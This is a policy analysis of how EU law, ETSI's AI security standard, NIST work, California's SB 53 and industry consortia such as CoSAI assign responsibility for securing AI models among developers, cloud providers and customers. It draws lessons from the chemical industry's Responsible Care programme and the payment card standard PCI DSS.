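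OASIS, which hosts CoSAI, might qualify as such an organisation. The proposal seems intended for specialised work such as OpenSSF's model signing and CoSAI's draft standard for agents' identities. But the European Parliament and member states still have to agree on it, and they haven't settled the conditions a specification would need to meet.

### ETSI's baseline standard

A third European body, ETSI, finished a standard for AI security much faster. The standard began as a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025, after a consultation in 2024. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

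ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It is based on a British voluntary code, which must have saved a great deal of time, and its definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects.

ETSI also didn't have to write the standard to satisfy the AI Act. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. Following every provision gives a company no presumption of compliance with the Act. A buyer could make the standard binding by citing it in a contract or government tender.

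Industry guidance influenced ETSI's standard, which cites frameworks from Amazon, Cisco, Google, OpenAI and OWASP as useful background, but companies don't have to follow those frameworks to conform. The standard does require developers to publish hashes of any model components they give to others. Hashing is the first step of model signing, but without a signature, an attacker who broke into a model hub could replace both the model and its hash.

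#### ETSI's five roles

ETSI divides the people and companies around an AI system into five groups.

| ETSI's role | Who belongs to it | In Lyft's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those who create or adapt a model or system | Anthropic and Lyft |
| System operators | Those who deploy or maintain a system, including for others under contract | Lyft, and perhaps AWS |
| Data custodians | Those who control access to data and set rules for its use | Lyft for its records, Anthropic for training data |
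| End-users | Employees and consumers who use the system | Drivers |
| Affected entities | People and technologies that the system affects only indirectly | Perhaps passengers |

None of these roles is designed for a cloud provider. AWS might be a system operator on Bedrock, because it runs models for other companies under contract. But ETSI mentions "cloud service operators" separately, as suppliers that developers and system operators use, which suggests it didn't mean to count them as system operators. A company that only rents out machines fits the definition even less well.

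ETSI addresses cloud companies indirectly, through provisions for their customers. Developers and system operators "should" make sure that their cloud contracts support the standard's infrastructure requirements. ETSI uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a developer could conform even if its cloud contract does not support them. ETSI does require developers and system operators to investigate external providers before working with them, but only recommends ensuring that those providers follow the standard.

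### American controls and California's SB 53

NIST is adapting its existing security documents to AI through a project called COSAiS (not to be confused with CoSAI). In August 2025 it proposed five control overlays, each of which would select and adjust controls from SP 800-53 for a particular situation. They would cover organisations that use generative AI, use or fine-tune predictive AI, run a single agent, run several agents, or develop AI. In January 2026 NIST published a discussion draft on predictive AI.

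If the FedRAMP programme adopted the overlays, cloud providers would have to follow them to sell AI services to federal agencies, and their private customers would probably benefit from the same safeguards.

NIST also published a preliminary draft of an AI profile for its Cybersecurity Framework in December 2025. The framework is a general list of security outcomes, and the profile helps organisations choose which ones to prioritise when they secure AI systems, use AI for defence or face attackers who use AI. CoSAI says NIST's separate AI risk framework defines what to do, while CoSAI's own framework defines who does it. The profile similarly could help an agency decide that a model needs better protection, but not which supplier should provide it.

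#### Security and incidents under SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and adds duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

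The developer must also describe how it uses national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Consortium work can enter the law directly through this requirement. If a developer cited the Frontier Model Forum's security brief, the state could then hold the developer to what it had published. But California doesn't specify which practices count, so a developer could choose the ones it already follows.

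Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days. If someone stole Claude's weights but caused no death or injury, Anthropic might have to report the theft to the EU but not to California.

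California's approach is too narrow here because it lets a developer wait until someone is injured before warning others about a stolen model. The best time to warn them is before anyone uses the model, when injuries can still be prevented.

SB 53 imposes no security duties on cloud companies for hosting other developers' models. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have regulated operators of large computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is small compared with the EU's maximum fines.

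### Who must secure the servers

These texts can differ greatly on the duty to secure the servers that run a model. Suppose AWS servers run a version of Claude for Bedrock customers, and that version is a systemic-risk model.

| | EU AI Act | ETSI EN 304 223 | CoSAI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the servers | Anthropic | Developers and system operators, so Anthropic and perhaps AWS | AWS |
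| The other company's part | AWS has no duty under Article 55 | The cloud contract should support the requirements | Anthropic supports AWS |
| Does it bind by itself? | Yes | No | No |

CoSAI's answer is the most natural one for engineers, because AWS owns the servers and can secure them. The answer also depends on how Anthropic delivers the model. If Anthropic rented raw machines from AWS for its own service, CoSAI would make AWS responsible for the hardware and network, and Anthropic responsible for the operating system and everything above it.

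Anthropic would be the model-serving provider on Microsoft Foundry, so CoSAI expects it to run models in isolated or confidential computing environments and to check, as each model loads, that nobody has altered it. Microsoft would still be accountable for the underlying machines.

Under EU rules, Anthropic has to ensure adequate protection whether it owns the servers, rents them or only delivers a model to somebody else's account. The division of responsibility is least certain under ETSI's standard, because it depends on whether AWS counts as a system operator.

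The EU and CoSAI don't necessarily contradict each other, since the EU's rules cover who answers to a regulator and CoSAI's table covers who answers to business partners. But a company that reads only CoSAI's table could badly misjudge its legal position. Suppose a technician copied Claude's weights from an AWS server that AWS had failed to secure. The Commission could ask Anthropic what it had done to prevent this, and it wouldn't be enough for Anthropic to reply that AWS was accountable. Anthropic would need to show that it had chosen its host carefully, demanded suitable safeguards and checked that AWS had them.

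If the Commission fined Anthropic anyway, its contract with AWS and the law governing that contract would determine whether AWS had to reimburse any of the fine. Anthropic couldn't recover the money merely by citing CoSAI's framework. It would be in a much stronger position if the contract made AWS responsible for securing the servers, gave Anthropic a way to verify that they were secure, and stated what AWS would owe if it failed to secure them.

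## Judging whether a consortium has worked

If a contract between Anthropic and AWS quoted CoSAI's division of duties, that would be good evidence that companies find the division useful. The length of CoSAI's publication list is much weaker evidence, because a company can sponsor and praise a document without changing anything it does. Five questions are more revealing, and people outside a consortium can at least try to answer them:

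- Does anyone besides the authors use the guidance?
- Have the consortium's members changed what they do?
- Can a third party check whether a company follows it?
- Does a company lose anything by ignoring it?
- Which important companies are missing?

The table applies these questions to some of the main AI security work of the five bodies.

| Body and its work | Outside use | Change by members | Third-party checks | Cost of ignoring it | Who is missing |
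|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI, responsibility framework | A little | No clear public evidence | Possible, using the evidence it lists | None, unless a contract cites it | Most kinds of customer, and apparently xAI and Chinese developers |
| Cloud Security Alliance, STAR for AI | Yes, including small companies | Some have filed answers | Yes, at Level 2 | Perhaps some sales | AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI; Anthropic is listed, but only with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
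| Frontier Model Forum, sharing agreement | No, only members take part | Yes, by their own account | No | A member that left would lose early warnings | Customers and most developers |
| Open Source Security Foundation, model signing | Yes | Yes, NVIDIA signs its models | Yes, with free software | Little, until recipients reject unsigned models | Recipients known to check signatures |
| OWASP, top-ten list for language models | Yes, Microsoft refers customers to it | Hard to tell, since volunteers write it | Partly, by trying the listed attacks | Little | Hard to tell, since anyone can volunteer |

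Model signing does best because software can test it. CoSAI's framework does worst, but it is only six months old, while the Cloud Security Alliance has had many years to persuade companies to use its registry.

### Evidence that companies use the guidance

A supplier could show that it accepts CoSAI's framework by publishing a mapping of who is accountable for each part of its products. The clearest example so far is Chuvala's mapping for Anthropic's products, which Anthropic hasn't endorsed. Chuvala also sells advice on applying the framework, and reported that mappings for xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex were planned for a companion website. Those would help buyers, but a supplier's own mapping would be much stronger evidence that it accepts the framework, because customers could hold the supplier to it.

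The six assessment tools in *CoSAI Wizards* are even weaker evidence of outside use, because they come from one of the framework's lead authors. The author has offered them to CoSAI, which hasn't endorsed them. When CoSAI reviewed its second year in July 2026, it listed its papers and new partners, but not how many companies follow its advice.

New contracts are another place to look for evidence that CoSAI's framework has worked. Its timetable gives a company 30 days to list its AI systems and suppliers, then a month to write the division of duties into its contracts. A company that started when CoSAI approved the framework could have had new contracts by the end of July. Most contracts are confidential, but public bodies often publish their tenders. If a hospital's tender required bidders to accept CoSAI's division of duties, that would be strong evidence that the framework matters to someone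 who didn't write it.

A company could also complete CoSAI's plan without learning whether it helps. CoSAI measures success partly by paperwork, namely whether a company has placed all of its AI systems in the framework's layers and categorised all of its suppliers. It would be better to measure whether clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents" and shortens vendors' sales cycles, as CoSAI promises. For instance, a company could record how long it takes to agree on who will fix each incident, both before and after adopting the framework.

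The Cloud Security Alliance has better evidence because companies have to file assessments with its registry. The registry held more than 3,400 by May 2026, according to Security Boulevard, though most were presumably for the older cloud programme. In a press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to reach Level 2 of STAR for AI.

Lesser-known companies have also filed self-assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026) contains one by an Australian software company, and the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for KapitalGPT* (2026) contains one by a provider of financial education. These companies don't appear to have helped write the controls, so their entries are real use by outsiders. But a self-assessment can't show that a company improved its security in order to give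 better answers.

Security Boulevard also points out that companies selling security products for agents were absent from the AI registry. Their absence is awkward because they sell protection against many of the risks the alliance wants companies to control. If these vendors don't find an entry worthwhile, their customers may wonder why they should ask other suppliers for one.

Download figures are good evidence of use only for software, such as the Model Context Protocol's development kits. Someone who downloads CoSAI's framework may never open the file.

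### What each absence costs

MeriTalk's report on CoSAI's launch and OASIS Open's later list of premier sponsors together name 19 organisations. None is a Chinese AI developer, xAI, or one of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoSAI has more than 40 partners, so some of these companies could be among the rest, but none seems to have a leading role.

The absence of Chinese developers from CoSAI matters because many companies run their models. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's models on its platform, and Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for testing the model, documenting its training data and disclosing flaws. A company that downloads an open model usually has no contract entitling it to any of this. If the developer also has no part in CoSAI, in practice whoever runs the model must take on these duties,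 if anyone does.

CoSAI hardly discusses this problem. It mentions DeepSeek only as a tool that employees might use, and its examples of foundation model developers are all American. The Cloud Security Alliance has more experience here. Its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* includes an audit route for Greater China in its cloud programme but lists no equivalent for AI.

xAI's absence probably costs less in CoSAI than it does in the Frontier Model Forum. A customer can apply CoSAI's framework to Grok without xAI's help, although xAI might reject the result. But a customer can't recreate the Forum's private warnings. If Anthropic told the Forum about a jailbreak that also worked on Grok, xAI might not find out until an attacker used it.

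Newer AI clouds rent out large numbers of AI chips, often with fewer services than AWS or Google. When a developer hosts a model on one of these clouds, the cloud has an important role in protecting the model's weights. Guidance that only the largest clouds helped write may assume staff and systems that smaller clouds lack.

Newer cloud providers sometimes join groups with the large ones. Nscale, an AI cloud company, is a founding member of the Trusted Tech Alliance along with Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to The Daily Star's *Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft among 15 firms forming Trusted Tech Alliance* (2026). That alliance has a much broader aim, to promote a secure and transparent technology industry, so joining it is a poor substitute for joining the groups that divide security duties.

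PayPal is the only customer identifiable in the framework's credits. This is probably the most serious gap, because the framework gives customers so much to do. CoSAI's main examples of regulated customers are in healthcare, finance and government, but no contributor gave an address at a hospital, bank or public agency. Some gave personal addresses, so one of them may work for a customer.

CoSAI's framework may suit large organisations best. Its model governance committee has an executive sponsor and a separate lead for each of the five layers. A clinic with one IT manager would have to give nearly all of these jobs to the same person, and CoSAI doesn't suggest which to do first. Customers can influence providers by taking part, as the large American banks did. Anthropic changed how it stored and reviewed prompts after working with them.

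### Whether the bodies have reduced overlap

Companies can now choose among several ways to divide responsibility for AI. Microsoft has one, and Manral proposed another on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog in 2023. In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published one on its blog that compares the model developer to a car manufacturer. CoSAI's framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's model for agents came out within a month of each other in 2026.

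Some overlap is useful because a later document can correct an earlier one's mistakes. For example, CoSAI separates the cloud provider from the model developer, which Manral didn't. But overlap lets suppliers choose whichever version gives them the least responsibility. A vendor selling a finished chatbot could cite Manral to leave much of the prompt filtering to the customer, while the customer could cite CoSAI to assign most of it to the vendor.

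OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance joined CoSAI's technical steering committee in 2026, and CoSAI says their participation ensures that the organisations' efforts "are aligned". It's too early to see much effect. CoSAI has since published papers on zero trust, MCP and model integrity, but it had already listed all three as forthcoming in the post that welcomed the new members. The new members probably had little influence over the choice of subjects.

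A joint document would be better evidence, as would one body withdrawing its own version and referring readers to another's. The Cloud Security Alliance didn't have to give up anything to join the committee and can still publish whatever it likes.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) made a small practical improvement to its registry in June 2026, when it announced that companies listed there could also display an AIUC-1 certificate for their agents. This saves buyers time because they can find several bodies' certificates in one place, but suppliers still have to earn each certificate separately.

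New groups are also appearing. NVIDIA, a premier sponsor of CoSAI, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance a week after CoSAI's post, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Unlike CoSAI, the new alliance campaigns for open models, but its planned exchange of security findings overlaps with several existing channels. A large company can easily support another alliance, but a hospital's security team has to work out which alliance's advice to follow.

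### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry tried voluntary rules long before the AI industry did. During the 1980s, the share of the public that viewed it favourably fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

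Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, which didn't require an outside check. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association hadn't expelled any member for failing to follow it.

King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the main analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies.

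The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have credited Responsible Care with impressive progress, even though companies outside the programme were doing at least as well. The same caution applies to the 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants reported in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, and to any AI consortium that reports its members' improvements without comparing them with those of non-members.

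A later study was less favourable to the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

Responsible Care may have done better on safety. Members' plants seem to have had fewer accidents than they would have had without it, though estimates of the effect vary widely. After the association began requiring outside certification, members' emissions don't seem to have fallen any faster relative to other plants' than before, so outside audits may be less effective than they appear.

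Level 1 of STAR for AI most closely resembles the early Responsible Care programme, because companies assess themselves and many of the controls concern policies and procedures. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix calls for independent audits at least once a year, but a company can publish a Level 1 entry without one. CoSAI's framework is weaker than Responsible Care in one respect, because sponsors don't have to adopt it.

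King and Lenox also warned that a company could cite its membership after an accident to argue that it hadn't been negligent. An AI vendor could cite CoSAI's framework in the same way after a leak.

Chemical pollution mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers, while a chatbot that leaks data can harm the business that bought it. AI customers therefore have more power to punish a careless supplier by leaving. But King and Lenox could measure each plant's pollution because the government made companies report it. There is no comparable public record of how often each company's AI system leaks data, so nobody could repeat the study for CoSAI's members.

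King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Their more hopeful example was the nuclear power industry, whose safety institute was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and the regulator ordered one shutdown. The European Commission can now fine the developers of the most capable models, so it could play a similar role.

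### The payment card standard

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, shows how private rules can have force without a law. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies combined their security programmes into one standard in 2004. They require the banks that process card payments to enforce it, and the banks write it into their contracts with shops. A shop that ignores the standard can be fined or lose the ability to take cards, which would put many shops out of business. The largest shops generally need an outside assessment every year, while small ones can usually complete a questionnaire instead.

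Even a standard with this much force doesn't prevent every breach. The American retailer Target passed an assessment against it about two months before thieves began stealing roughly 40 million card numbers from the company in late 2013. But a shop has a strong reason to read the standard, whereas AI companies have no such reason to read most consortium guidance.

AI products also depend on a chain of contracts, so a similar arrangement is possible. AWS could refuse to offer a model on Bedrock until its developer published answers to the AI Controls Matrix. Anthropic would have to take this seriously, because a large part of its revenue comes through cloud providers' marketplaces.

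However, AWS is unlikely to push very hard. Few shops can do without Visa and Mastercard, but Anthropic could still sell Claude through Google and Microsoft. Amazon also owns a large share of Anthropic. The card companies had the narrower problem of protecting card numbers, whose theft costs banks money in a fairly predictable way. An AI system can fail in many more ways, and AI companies don't agree on which failures matter most.

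The card standard also illustrates a risk for customers, since the card companies wrote the rules and shops had to do much of the work. If the largest AI suppliers enforced their own guidance in the same way, a smaller company would have less room than it has now to negotiate a fairer division of duties.

### Whether suppliers push duties onto customers

When CoSAI launched in 2024, Peter Wood, the technology chief of Spectrum Search, worried that large companies would write guidelines for their own benefit and use them to keep out smaller competitors (ITPro, *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety*).

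CoSAI's published assignments allow a rough test. Its detailed tables cover 17 duties, including five on employees' use of outside AI tools such as ChatGPT. For 12 of the 17, CoSAI also names a separate party to do the work.

| Party | Duties it is accountable for | Duties where it does the work for another party |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 7 | 6 |
| Application developer | 4 | 5 |
| Model developer | 4 | 0 |
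| Cloud provider | 1 | 1 |
| Provider of an outside AI tool | 1 | 0 |
| Agent platform | 0 | 0 |

At first this looks bad for customers, especially those that build their own applications. Lyft would be accountable for 11 of the 17 duties. It would also do the work in 11 of the 12 cases where CoSAI separates the work from the accountability, although in some of these it would also be the accountable party.

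However, the customer's seven duties are mostly reasonable. They include training its staff, deciding who gets access and writing its rules on AI use, which it would be strange to ask Anthropic to do for Lyft. The most doubtful is detecting "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without permission. CoSAI marks the tool's provider as not involved, even though the provider could often recognise a company's email addresses among its users and offer to tell the company.

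CoSAI also assigns some duties against the model developers' interests. It makes them accountable for fine-tuning and content filtering that other companies carry out, and for a model's weakness to prompt injection. AWS's own documentation makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. A consortium with several suppliers has therefore given customers better terms on prompt injection than one large supplier did alone.

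The model developers may have accepted this because CoSAI sets no penalty for a developer that fails in its duties. A customer whose chatbot leaks data, however, may face regulators and lawsuits regardless of the framework. The suppliers' self-interest is easier to see in what they left out than in the list of duties. A group with more customers in it would probably have asked for compensation, deadlines for fixing flaws, or a right to test the model.

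Wood's concern about smaller competitors has less support so far. Anyone can read CoSAI's guidance for free, and small companies have filed entries in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry. This could change if large customers began to demand expensive audits from every supplier.

#### Expertise, speed and the alternatives

The best reason to let suppliers write the guidance is that they know things nobody else does. Anthropic has seen how attackers try to mislead Claude, and AWS knows what its staff can reach on its servers. A regulator without their help could easily write rules that no engineer could follow. But this doesn't justify leaving out customers, who also know things that suppliers don't. AWS, for example, doesn't know how many alerts a hospital's security team can investigate overnight.

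Consortia can also be fast, and ITPro notes that standards might take longer if governments had to write them alone. CoSAI finished its framework much faster than the European standards bodies are finishing their standards, though it did not have to meet legal requirements. Governments can also be quick. The British government quickly wrote the code that became ETSI's standard.

Defenders of consortia can also argue that the alternative in the near future would probably be each supplier's standard terms, which most customers can't negotiate. A small company is better off citing CoSAI's framework, despite its gaps, than arguing with AWS without one. But CoSAI could still broaden its steering committee before it starts on a second version. Its rules already let the board appoint a few people from outside the sponsors, and some of them could come from hospitals, retailers and public agencies.
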